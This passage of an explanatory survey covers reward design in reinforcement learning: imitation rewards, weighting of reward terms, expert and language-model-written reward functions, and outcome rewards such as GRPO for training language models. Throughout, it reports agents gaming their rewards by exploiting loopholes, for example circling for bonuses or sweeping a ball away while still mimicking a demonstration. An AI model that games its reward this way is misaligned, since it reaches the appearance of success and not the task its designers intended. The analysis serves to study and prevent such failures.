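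The main version of ORCA learned from the TemporalOT reward for the first half of training. Without this pretraining, the arm ignored the stick and pushed the bottle directly. It had started close enough to the stick to earn partial credit for the early frames. Pretraining raised the score on that task from 0.46 to 1.25, but lowered the score on opening a door from 1.60 to 0.89. The benefit was clearer when the video ran at the right speed throughout, with the average score rising from 0.33 to 0.57.

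In a second set of tests, a simulated humanoid had to raise or lower its arms while staying on its feet. Out of 120 steps, agents succeeded for an average of 62.9 with ORCA alone, 43.3 with ORCA after TemporalOT pretraining and 6.6 with TemporalOT alone. Pretraining hurt here, presumably because TemporalOT taught the humanoid so little.

#### Measuring distance on the right features

The results of the humanoid tests also depended heavily on how distance was measured. Huey and colleagues first measured it with standard image-recognition networks, and training failed whichever matching method they used. They then trained a network on about 9,000 images to estimate the positions of the humanoid's joints. When the humanoid fell over, which the training images covered poorly, the network still estimated the joint positions of an upright body, so the reward stayed high. They fixed this by scaling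 down the reward for unfamiliar images.

ORCA also fails if the demonstration includes a frame the agent can't reach, such as a pose its joints don't allow. Coverage is a product, so one bad match lowers the credit for everything after it.

### Mastering the early steps first

An agent's frames can look like the demonstration even when it fails at the task. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used an optimal transport reward to train a simulated arm to pick up a basketball and drop it in a basket. The arm swept the ball out of the camera's view and then moved its empty gripper to the basket. Most of its frames still resembled the demonstration because the gripper followed the right path.

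When the researchers rewarded similarity to only the opening part of the demonstration, the arm quickly learned to grasp the ball. When they used the whole demonstration, the arm sometimes lifted the ball during exploration but then dropped it or failed to move on, which lost more similarity in the later frames than the grasp had gained in the early ones. A value-based learner therefore estimates a lower value for grasping than for not grasping. A handwritten reward would normally avoid this problem by giving no reward for moving to the basket unless the gripper holds the ball.

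Liu and colleagues' solution is to start with a low discount factor, so that later rewards hardly count, and raise it as the agent masters more of the demonstration. If the agent can follow the first k steps, the discount factor is

γ = 0.2^(1/k)

This is 0.85 after 10 mastered steps and 0.98 after 100. The first reward beyond the mastered part always has a weight of 0.2, and later rewards have smaller weights.

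To measure k, the program finds the demonstration frame most similar to each of the agent's frames and records that frame's number. A trip might produce 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7. The longest increasing sequence within this list, allowing for gaps, has five numbers (for example, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7), so the score is 5. The program raises k by one when the agent's score over the first k + 1 steps is at least 90% of the lowest score between any two demonstrations.

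On nine Meta-World tasks, with ten demonstrations each and eight training runs per method, the schedule had the highest final success rate on seven and learned faster than the alternatives on eight, though the abstract claims a significant advantage on all nine. It also did better than four fixed discount factors and two schedules that raised the discount factor at a preset pace. The value of 0.2 is a compromise, since lower values helped with basketball, where an early step is critical, and higher values helped with an assembly task that is hardest near the end.

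A designer who uses such a schedule should make sure that it finishes. The best policy can depend on the discount factor, as it does for the dock robot, so a schedule that stops early can leave the agent with a different policy from the one the designer intended.

### Learned discriminators

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) doesn't require the designer to choose a distance. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's. The discriminator outputs D(s, a), an estimate of the probability that action a in state s came from the demonstrator. The agent earns more reward for actions with a higher D(s, a). The discriminator keeps training on the agent's new behaviour as the agent improves, so the reward keeps changing.

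*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the formula for turning D into a reward can matter as much as what the discriminator has learned. The table lists three common formulas and the reward each gives when an untrained discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything.

| Reward | Sign | Reward when D = 0.5 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | 0.69 | Long episodes |
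| log D | Always negative | −0.69 | Short episodes |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | Short episodes early in training |

Early in training, the agent is easy to distinguish from an expert, so D is low and the third formula gives nearly every move a negative reward, which favours short episodes.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that has three states, which could be the dock robot's start, a doorway and the dock. The demonstrator goes from the start to the doorway and on to the dock. The learner goes to the doorway, back to the start, to the doorway again and then to the dock. The move to the doorway makes up half of each trajectory, so the best possible discriminator gives it a D of 1/2. The move to the dock makes up half of the demonstrator's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so its D is 2/3. The demonstrator never steps back, so D for that move is 0. Under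 the positive formula the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are

Demonstrator's route: 0.69 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 1.68

Route with a detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.69 + 0.729 × 1.10 = 2.06

The detour has the higher return at any discount factor above about 0.73. This is the same problem as the bicycle's circling, although no one wrote this bonus by hand.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, using the positive formula and a discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent received the same positive reward at every step, which was enough to teach it to stay upright. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions. Good results on such a task are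 weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

The usual code gives zero reward after an episode ends, which is the highest possible reward under the negative formula and the lowest under the positive one. Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial final state to both the demonstrator's and the agent's trajectories, and let the discriminator learn a reward, r_end, for it. Ending the episode is then worth γ × r_end/(1 − γ) instead of 0. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly, using 600 human demonstrations. The arm failed completely with the positive formula and no final state, but learned quickly with their method.

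However, all endings share the same final state. The dock robot would get the same learned reward for falling off the ledge as for arriving at the dock, so a designer who cares about the difference should probably give the two endings separate final states.

### When the demonstration isn't the best route

An agent rewarded for similarity copies the demonstrator's mistakes and gets no credit for a better route. Having several demonstrations helps somewhat. Peng and colleagues reward a character for its similarity to whichever recording it currently matches best, so it can switch between recordings, but it still gets no reward for a movement that isn't in any of them.

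#### Similarity as a potential

A designer who trusts the task reward can turn the demonstration into a potential and use it to add shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged. For the dock robot, the potential could rise from 0.1 to 0.7 along the seven positions of the demonstrated route and be 0 everywhere else, including the start and the dock. The first move along the long route then earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09, while the first move toward the ledge earns nothing. This encourages a robot that is just starting to learn to follow the demonstrated route. But the discounted shaping rewards add up to zero over any complete trip, so the ledge is still worth 0.656 and the long route 0.478, and the robot can't gain by lingering.

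Scores such as optimal transport or ordered coverage depend on the whole trajectory so far. To use one as a potential, the designer has to add the relevant history, such as the number of demonstration frames the agent has covered, to the state.

#### A similarity reward that fades

The designer can also reduce the similarity reward to zero during training, as Behboudian and colleagues do with advice. If b starts at 0.05, the robot first learns the long route. Once b falls below 0.034, taking the ledge becomes the best policy again, but as with advice, the robot will discover this only if it is still exploring.

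#### Keeping the task score near its best

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, make similarity the objective and the task a constraint. Their method, ConsMimic, looks for the policy that

maximises similarity subject to task return ≥ α × best task return

A Lagrangian multiplier sets the balance between the two during training. Nobody knows the best task return in advance, so training starts with the task reward alone and uses the return it reaches as a first estimate. The estimate rises if the agent later exceeds it.

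The researchers chose demonstrations that didn't fit the tasks. A robot arm had to reach a target efficiently, but its demonstrations followed wavy paths. A four-legged robot had to move sideways with demonstrations of mostly forward trotting, and a humanoid had to cross stairs and stepping stones with demonstrations of someone walking on flat ground. When similarity made up half of the total reward, the humanoid imitated well but failed on the stairs and the stones. ConsMimic came close to the task score of an agent trained without demonstrations and imitated better than any other method that solved the tasks.

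The share α controls the compromise. On the reaching task, the arm ignored the demonstration at α = 1, imitated some of its style at 0.9 and fully copied its wavy path at 0.8.

They also ran the trained policy on a real four-legged robot, where it used 14.5% less mechanical energy than one trained on the task reward alone. The averages were 1,143 and 1,337 joules, but the standard deviations over eight rounds were 450 and 515, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The change in gait is more convincing, since each foot spent 0.37 seconds in the air per step instead of 0.28, with much less variation.

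For the dock robot, α = 0.9 requires an expected return of at least 0.590. In theory the robot would follow the demonstrated long route on 37% of its trips and take the ledge on the rest. It would follow the demonstration every time only if α were below 0.73.

All three remedies treat the task reward as more reliable than the demonstration, which makes sense when a humanoid has to climb stairs and the recording shows a flat floor. But the dock reward ignores falls, and the demonstrator may have taken the long route to avoid them. In that case, the designer should correct the task reward before giving it priority over the demonstration. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't separate useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones.

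### Where similarity sends the agent

A demonstration can provide starting states that an agent would almost never reach by chance. To learn a backflip, a character must first learn a well-coordinated jump, but jumping without landing earns less reward than not jumping. Peng and colleagues therefore started each episode at a random moment of the recording, so the character sometimes began in mid-air or just before landing. They found that this and ending the episode after a fall were critical for learning the more acrobatic movements.

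In the earlier task of ten choices among four actions, a random learner that always starts from the beginning succeeds about once in a million tries. If each try starts at a random position along a demonstration, it succeeds about once in 30, mainly because one try in ten starts a single choice away from the goal. Starting partway through requires a simulator or some other way to place the agent at a chosen position, which is difficult with a physical robot.

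Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023), in *Teach a Robot to FISH*, got a similar benefit on real robots by starting from a policy that copied the demonstrations. That policy alone succeeded in 0% to 50% of trials, depending on the task and the copying method. A second policy then learned corrections to its actions from an optimal transport reward. With less than a minute of demonstrations and at most 20 minutes of practice per task, the robots succeeded in an average of 93% of trials over nine tasks, which included inserting a key, flipping a bagel and picking up a dollar bill. An earlier method that also used optimal transport but adjusted the copied policy itself averaged 24%. Each task had only 5 or 10 test trials, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The copied policy probably also made the weakness of optimal transport less visible, since it already performed the steps in roughly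 the right order.

Keeping an agent close to an ideal trajectory also keeps it away from other states, which can be useful. Haldar and colleagues limited the corrections to the directions in which the robot needed to adapt, which sped up learning and kept the robot out of undesirable positions. But when they also used a method that held the corrections back, success fell from 9 to 4 trials in 10 on flipping the bagel, and from 8 to 4 on picking up the bill. The arm with the basketball stopped trying to grasp the ball once it had found an easier way to resemble the demonstrator. A dock robot rewarded for similarity to the long route may never try crossing the ledge slowly.

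## Combining the terms in one reward function

A designer who wants the dock robot to arrive, make progress, avoid falls, explore and follow a demonstration usually adds the terms together:

reward = goal + w₁ × progress − w₂ × harm + w₃ × novelty + w₄ × similarity

The weights determine how much of one outcome offsets another. Suppose the robot earns 1 for docking, 0.3 for every move toward the dock, 0.1 for every new square and 0.05 for every move along the demonstrated long route except the last one, into the dock. It loses 3 for a fall. Without discounting, one fall cancels the reward from 3 arrivals, 10 moves toward the dock, 30 new squares or 60 moves along the long route. A designer who chooses these weights is accepting a fall in exchange for 30 new squares, which few would do knowingly.

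The rates also depend on timing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fall on move 20 lowers the return at the start by only 3 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.41. Reaching five new squares in the first five moves would offset that. Because the weights are constant, they also can't cap how much risk exploration justifies, so any cap has to be set outside the reward.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, show that an agent's success can depend heavily on the weight given to a novelty bonus. In a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, agents without a novelty bonus succeeded in 99.8% of episodes. With a novelty bonus from random network distillation (RND), the success rate was 100% at a weight of 0.01, 14.8% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. On a larger version of the task, a reward written by a language model gave a success rate of 58.3%, which fell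 to 0.1% when a novelty bonus was added to it.

### Scoring states one at a time

A designer who scores each state by how good it seems can easily get the relative weights of the reward terms wrong. Booth and colleagues studied this in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world mentioned earlier in which an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent is fed. Each meal counts for one step. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

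One of the experts in their study reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and not being thirsty is better than being fed. That led to these rewards per step:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Hungry, thirsty | −1.0 |

Each reward is reasonable for its state, yet the best policy is to stay at the water and drink until the episode ends. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats about ten meals (10) and walks back hungry and thirsty (−9). It earns 3.7 over 28 steps, while an agent that stays at the water earns up to 8.4 in the same time. Most trips are less lucky, since the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food 61% of the time.

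Of the 30 experts, 83% scored states in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. One expert remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same expert's reward function still gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

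### Trial and error among experts

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two universities who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined theirs by trial and error. For the first version, 15 had used intuition and 15 had borrowed someone else's function, while only 10 had started from a performance objective (respondents could give several answers). Seven had found their agent exploiting a loophole in the reward.

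People who design a reward function by trial and error test it with one learner at a time, so Booth and colleagues asked whether a function that works with one learner also works with another. They generated 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by giving each of the four states a value between −1 and 1, leaving out some that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained a Q-learner ten times with each function and ranked the functions by how many steps the agent was fed during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

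They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so the two rankings agreed on the order of just over half of all pairs. The other changes of discount factor gave 0.04 and 0.12, and a change of learning rate gave 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 functions. Five of the six pairwise comparisons gave values between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth, between two policy-gradient methods, gave 0.25.

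Chance probably explains some of this disorder, since many of the functions may be about equally good and each score averages only ten runs. But the most extreme cases persisted when the researchers trained 1,000 more agents. With one function, agents averaged 87,000 to 102,000 fed steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99. A reward function that worked with one learner may therefore fail with another, even on the same task.

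The 30 experts who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty each had an hour. The term "expert" is somewhat loose, since 17 were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the true measure alone, but 97% of the participants added shaping rewards anyway. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward, so poor training can't explain the failures. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour. With opposite corners, only 47% did, which gives the 53% failure rate mentioned earlier. On the larger of the two grids, only 4 of 12 succeeded.

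The researchers see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they considered, rather than as a complete definition of the task.

They also report overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) overfitted their reward to their algorithm or its settings. An expert counted as overfitting if an earlier attempt beat the final one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, using any of three standard algorithms. That is a low threshold, only four steps per 200-step episode. Some cases were much clearer, such as an expert who abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm for one that scored 1,031. Still, the 53% figure is more reliable. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the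 task and once as a setting of the learner, much as Sorg separated the designer's score from the agent's reward.

### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can do some of this trial and error. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, used GPT-4 to write reward functions as code, trained agents with them in a fast simulator, and revised the more successful ones. According to Wang and colleagues, it searched hundreds of candidates. Bahrpeyma notes that Eureka selects rewards by measured task performance, without proof that the best policy is the intended one.

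Wang and colleagues wanted to know why such rewards fail. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for grid-world tasks from a short description, and found two common faults:

- Reward flooding, in which small rewards on every step add up to more than the task is worth. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
- Misunderstanding the program, for example by confusing the number that means "turn left" with the one that means "move forward".

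Shaping rewards too small to matter were a rarer fault.

Their remedy is to train an agent for 500 episodes, check the results, and return the model's code to it with a diagnosis. The program warns of reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, and of weak shaping if both are below 0.1. After up to three revisions, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

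| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In one DoorKey run, the first version of the reward function gave 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The revisions removed the holding bonus, and the success rate rose from 29% in the first short test to 99% in the final training. On LavaGap and FourRooms, however, the agents did best with no shaping.

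The diagnosis contributed less to the gains than the table suggests, and most of the improvement seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes in advance. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, with a request to do better, its success rate was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then put a full description of the program and a list of mistakes into the first prompt, and tested three models on both tasks. Claude Opus 5's first attempts reached 91.1% and 84.2%. Revision changed the six success rates by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

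The warnings can also make results worse. In a test with three runs, switching off the reward-hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Two simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and an average reward of about 2,000. It reported reward hacking every time, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward. An automatic check like this needs a success measure that is separate from the reward and suits the task.

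### Changing the balance during training

Many methods change the weights during training because an agent needs more guidance at the start than at the end. The designer can set a schedule in advance, let a program learn the weights, or let a term fade as the agent gains experience.

A scheduled weight leaves the best policy unchanged if it is part of a potential:

F = γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

where wₖ is the weight when the agent leaves s and wₖ₊₁ the weight when it arrives in s′. Bahrpeyma found that the scheduled methods in the review multiply a fixed term by the weight instead, which loses the guarantee. Take the dock potential of −0.5 per remaining move, and suppose the weight drops from 1 to 0 after the first move. A robot that stepped forward keeps its 0.65 and one that stood still keeps its 0.20, with no later rewards to even them out. When the weight is inside the potential, both end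 up with 2. Another solution is to change the weight only between episodes, because a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential.

Learning the weights requires two loops. The inner loop trains the agent on the weighted reward, and the outer loop adjusts the weights to improve the agent's score on the real task. The outer loop can detect when a term hurts performance, which a fixed schedule can't. But none of the additive methods Bahrpeyma compared both adjusts the reward based on measured performance and has a proof that the best policy stays the same. Such a method could still exist, and the review was not a systematic search.

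Terms that fade over time include novelty bonuses, advice and similarity rewards. Bahrpeyma also describes a 2018 method by Marom and Rosman in which the designer's prior beliefs about the reward lose influence as evidence accumulates. Under suitable conditions, a Q-learner using this method still finds the best policy for the original task.

Changing a weight changes the potential, so the earlier warning about replayed experience applies here too. A program that stores only the total reward for each move can't recompute it under the new weights, so it should store each term separately and apply the current weights when it samples the move.

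Bahrpeyma also says that practice often departs from theory in reward normalisation, the automatic rescaling of rewards during training. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number is harmless, but a changing scale acts like a changing weight. Subtracting the average reward amounts to adding a step cost or a bonus for staying alive.

Normalising each term separately is worse, because it can cancel the designer's weights. If the robot falls on 10% of its trips, a fall penalty of 3 has a standard deviation of 0.9 across trips, and dividing by that gives a penalty of about 3.3. A penalty of 30 has a standard deviation of 9, so it also becomes about 3.3. Once the robot falls on only 1% of its trips, both become about 10, because the normalised penalty depends only on how often the robot falls.

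### A procedure for the dock robot

The designer should start with a measure of success that doesn't depend on how the robot learns. For example, the robot's owner might score a trip as 1 if the robot reaches the dock within 20 moves, −2 if it falls and 0 otherwise, then subtract 0.02 for every move. This score may be too sparse to learn from, but the designer only needs it to evaluate the result of training.

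The next step is to rank a few trajectories by hand, including some that a badly designed reward might favour, and compare that ranking with their returns. The draft reward in the table is the weighted sum from the start of this section, after the novelty bonus has faded to zero. On the long route, the first two moves lead away from the dock and the other six lead toward it.

| Trajectory | Owner's score | Draft reward | Revised reward |
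|---|---|---|---|
| Short route without a fall | 0.92 | 1.76 | 0.63 |
| Long route | 0.84 | 1.88 | 0.38 |
| Standing still for 20 moves | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Stepping back and forth beside the dock until move 20 | −0.40 | 1.66 | −0.10 |
| Falling on move 2 | −2.04 | −2.40 | −2.80 |

The draft reward function gives the long route a higher return than a safe trip along the short one, and stepping back and forth earns a return close to both. Removing the similarity reward would lower the long route's return to 1.62, below that of stepping back and forth.

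Adding up each term separately shows why. On the long route, the progress bonus contributes 1.14, the similarity reward 0.26 and the dock reward, which is the reward for the actual task, only 0.48, or about a quarter of the total. The revised version drops the similarity reward and replaces the progress bonus with a potential that starts at 0.1 and is 0 whenever an episode ends. This subtracts 0.1 from every trajectory's total, so only the dock reward and the fall penalty determine how the trajectories rank, and the ranking now matches the owner's.

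Single trajectories don't show whether the robot will take the right risks, so the designer should also compare policies. By the owner's score, crossing the ledge slowly averages 0.87, the long route 0.84 and the fast crossing 0.62. The revised reward ranks them the same way, at 0.52, 0.38 and 0.29.

Booth and colleagues' results suggest repeating the check in other layouts. If the long route takes 12 moves and the robot can't cross slowly, the owner still prefers the long route, by 0.76 to 0.62. But discounting lowers the long route's return to 0.21, so the robot would take the ledge unless the fall penalty were above 3.8.

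Then the designer trains the robot several times with the full reward and several times with each term removed in turn. Removing the fall penalty should send the robot back to the fast crossing and cut the owner's score from 0.87 to about 0.62, which would show that the penalty is needed. Removing the potential shouldn't change the best policy, and if the robot learns just as fast without it, the designer can delete it. Removing the dock reward should leave the robot with no reason to go anywhere. If it still earns a high return, the other terms are determining what it learns.

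The designer should choose between the versions using only the owner's score. The draft produces returns of up to 1.88 and the revised reward never exceeds 0.63, so a designer who compared returns would keep the draft. Six of the 24 practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had evaluated their reward functions by plotting the returns from those functions while changing them.

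## Outcome rewards in training language models

Developers who train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems often use the simplest option, which is to reward only a correct final result and not the intermediate steps. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code on tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

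The language model is the policy. The state is the problem plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the answer is complete. A model that picked tokens at random would almost never earn a reward, but earlier training on large amounts of text gives language models a far better starting policy. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that already solved 63.2% of MATH, a set of competition math problems, on a single attempt.

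### Learning from a group of attempts

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times, often 8 or 16, and compares the attempts with one another. Each correct attempt earns 1 and each wrong one 0. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for every attempt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in attempts with a negative advantage. If one attempt in eight is correct, and rewards are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct attempt's advantage is 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong attempt's is −0.125/0.331 = −0.38.

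| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, as with the video puzzles. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time succeeds at least once in 57% of its groups of eight attempts, but at a 1% solve rate this falls to 8%. The starting policy therefore matters as much here as the goal-hit rate did for robots.

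The formula also cancels the size of the rewards, as normalisation did with the fall penalty. Wrong answers could earn −1 or −100 instead of 0 without changing the advantages. The developer therefore can't make the model more cautious by increasing the penalty for wrong answers unless there is a third outcome, such as declining to answer, with its own reward.

### Grading the answer or the steps

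Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces any mistakes and detours on the way to it. A process reward instead scores each step of the reasoning.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of training on outcomes. Zhu and colleagues cite it as evidence that outcome rewards can produce long chains of reasoning in which the model checks its own work. The main argument for outcome rewards, given in *VeriGate* (2026), is that they are reliable and hard to game when the checker is trustworthy. A grader that scores each step is usually another trained network, so it can be biased, and the model may learn to write steps that score well without being right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that step grades are harder to collect.

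*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that outcome rewards also reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind a model's correct answers to grade-school problems that it solved in under 5% of its attempts. The model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems before training, and for 23 of 25 after it. Most of the correct answers could still have come from faulty reasoning, because the check counted a problem if just one of its solutions was sound.

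Step rewards can go wrong in the same way as the bicycle's progress bonus. If every acceptable step earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, ten pointless but valid steps earn as much as a correct answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-by-step feedback can produce overly long reasoning unless there is an overall limit.

A safer version rewards each step by how much it changes the model's chance of success. Suppose the model solves a problem in 30% of attempts. Setting up the right equation raises its chance of success to 60%, a sign error then lowers it to 5%, and the model finally gives a wrong answer. The rewards for these steps are +0.30, −0.55 and −0.05, which add up to −0.30. Every correct solution to this problem receives 0.70 in total, however many steps it takes, so padding doesn't increase the reward. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, with the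 chance of success as the potential.

The developer can estimate these chances by having the model finish the solution many times from each point. With 20 continuations per step, an estimate near 50% has a typical error of 11 percentage points, and a ten-step solution needs 200 continuations. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that this method can't be used with robots, because nobody can reset them to an arbitrary state. Training a network to predict the chance of success takes less computation, but the developer then depends on a learned grader again.

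The video-puzzle experiment gave mixed evidence on whether finer rewards lead to better results.

### Right answers and wrong answers

For a language model, exploration means variety among its attempts. Researchers measure it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 2% chance on every problem therefore has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99.4%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

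Zhu and colleagues tested which part of the reward preserves this variety. They trained one copy of a model only on its correct attempts, raising their probability, and another only on its wrong attempts, lowering theirs. All the models trained on 7,500 MATH problems, making eight attempts at each. The table shows their success rates on new problems from MATH and from AIME 2025, a harder competition.

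| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with correct attempts weighted at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The model that learned only from its mistakes did almost as well on a single attempt as the one trained with GRPO, and its performance did not drop at 256 attempts. Learning only from successes nearly tripled the share of MATH problems that the model never solved, from 3.1% to 8.8%. The AIME results at 256 attempts are much weaker evidence, because the competition has 30 problems and the highest and lowest scores differ by only four.

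The explanation lies in how an update to one token affects the others. Suppose a model starts a certain problem with algebra 60% of the time, with geometry 30% of the time, and with a faulty shortcut 10% of the time. The model calculates these probabilities from a score for each option. When an attempt succeeds, the update raises the score of the option it used in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is that option's probability, and lowers every other score by π times the other option's probability. When an attempt fails, the signs reverse. Up to a constant, the changes are:

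| Attempt | Algebra | Geometry | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra succeeds | +0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Shortcut fails | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

Rewarding algebra makes a model less likely to use geometry, even though geometry also works. Penalising the shortcut makes both methods more likely and hardly changes their relative likelihood.

A robot that learns only from penalties tends to stop moving, but a language model has to write something, so penalising one option makes others more likely. The penalty helps only if the model already favours good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues tested two models, both from the Qwen family, which is strong at mathematics, and recommend giving more weight to wrong answers when the model starts out strong. The choice of wrong answers may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn substantially more from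 near misses than from random errors.

### Entropy collapse

Training on correct answers also lowers the policy's entropy, the measure of spread that an entropy bonus rewards. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, entropy dropped quickly in the model trained only on successes and stayed near its original level in the one trained only on mistakes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse, in which the model concentrates probability on a few tokens and stops finding new lines of reasoning.

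*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, reports that entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of one run. If these figures use natural logarithms, the model went from the equivalent of choosing among 1.21 equally likely tokens at each position to choosing among 1.07. Most tokens in a text are nearly certain, so a small drop in average entropy can mean that the model has lost most of its real alternatives.

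*No Free Lunch* (2025) describes a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to the results of such training:

performance = b − a × e^H

where H is the entropy and a and b are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, but it can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. If the formula holds, a model that has lost nearly all its entropy has little left to gain from the same training.

*CE-GPPO* (2025) lists two common remedies for low entropy. One is to add an entropy bonus, and the other is to loosen the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability, so that unlikely tokens can become likelier faster. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite problem, an "entropy explosion", in which the model's choices become so random that noise overwhelms the reward signal.

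Yue and colleagues made a trained model choose its tokens more randomly until its entropy matched the original model's. Given many attempts at each problem, the trained model then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the original.

### Bonuses for rare answers

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that the loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. The model gave fewer different answers to unsolved problems than it did before training, even though GRPO makes no update on a problem until some attempt succeeds. By the end of training, it had solved fewer of the training problems than the original model did with the same number of attempts.

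Song and colleagues based a count bonus on final answers because long solutions almost never repeat exactly, while the original models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. The bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem. They left the answer's tokens out of the update so that the model couldn't learn to get the bonus by writing an unusual number after the same reasoning.

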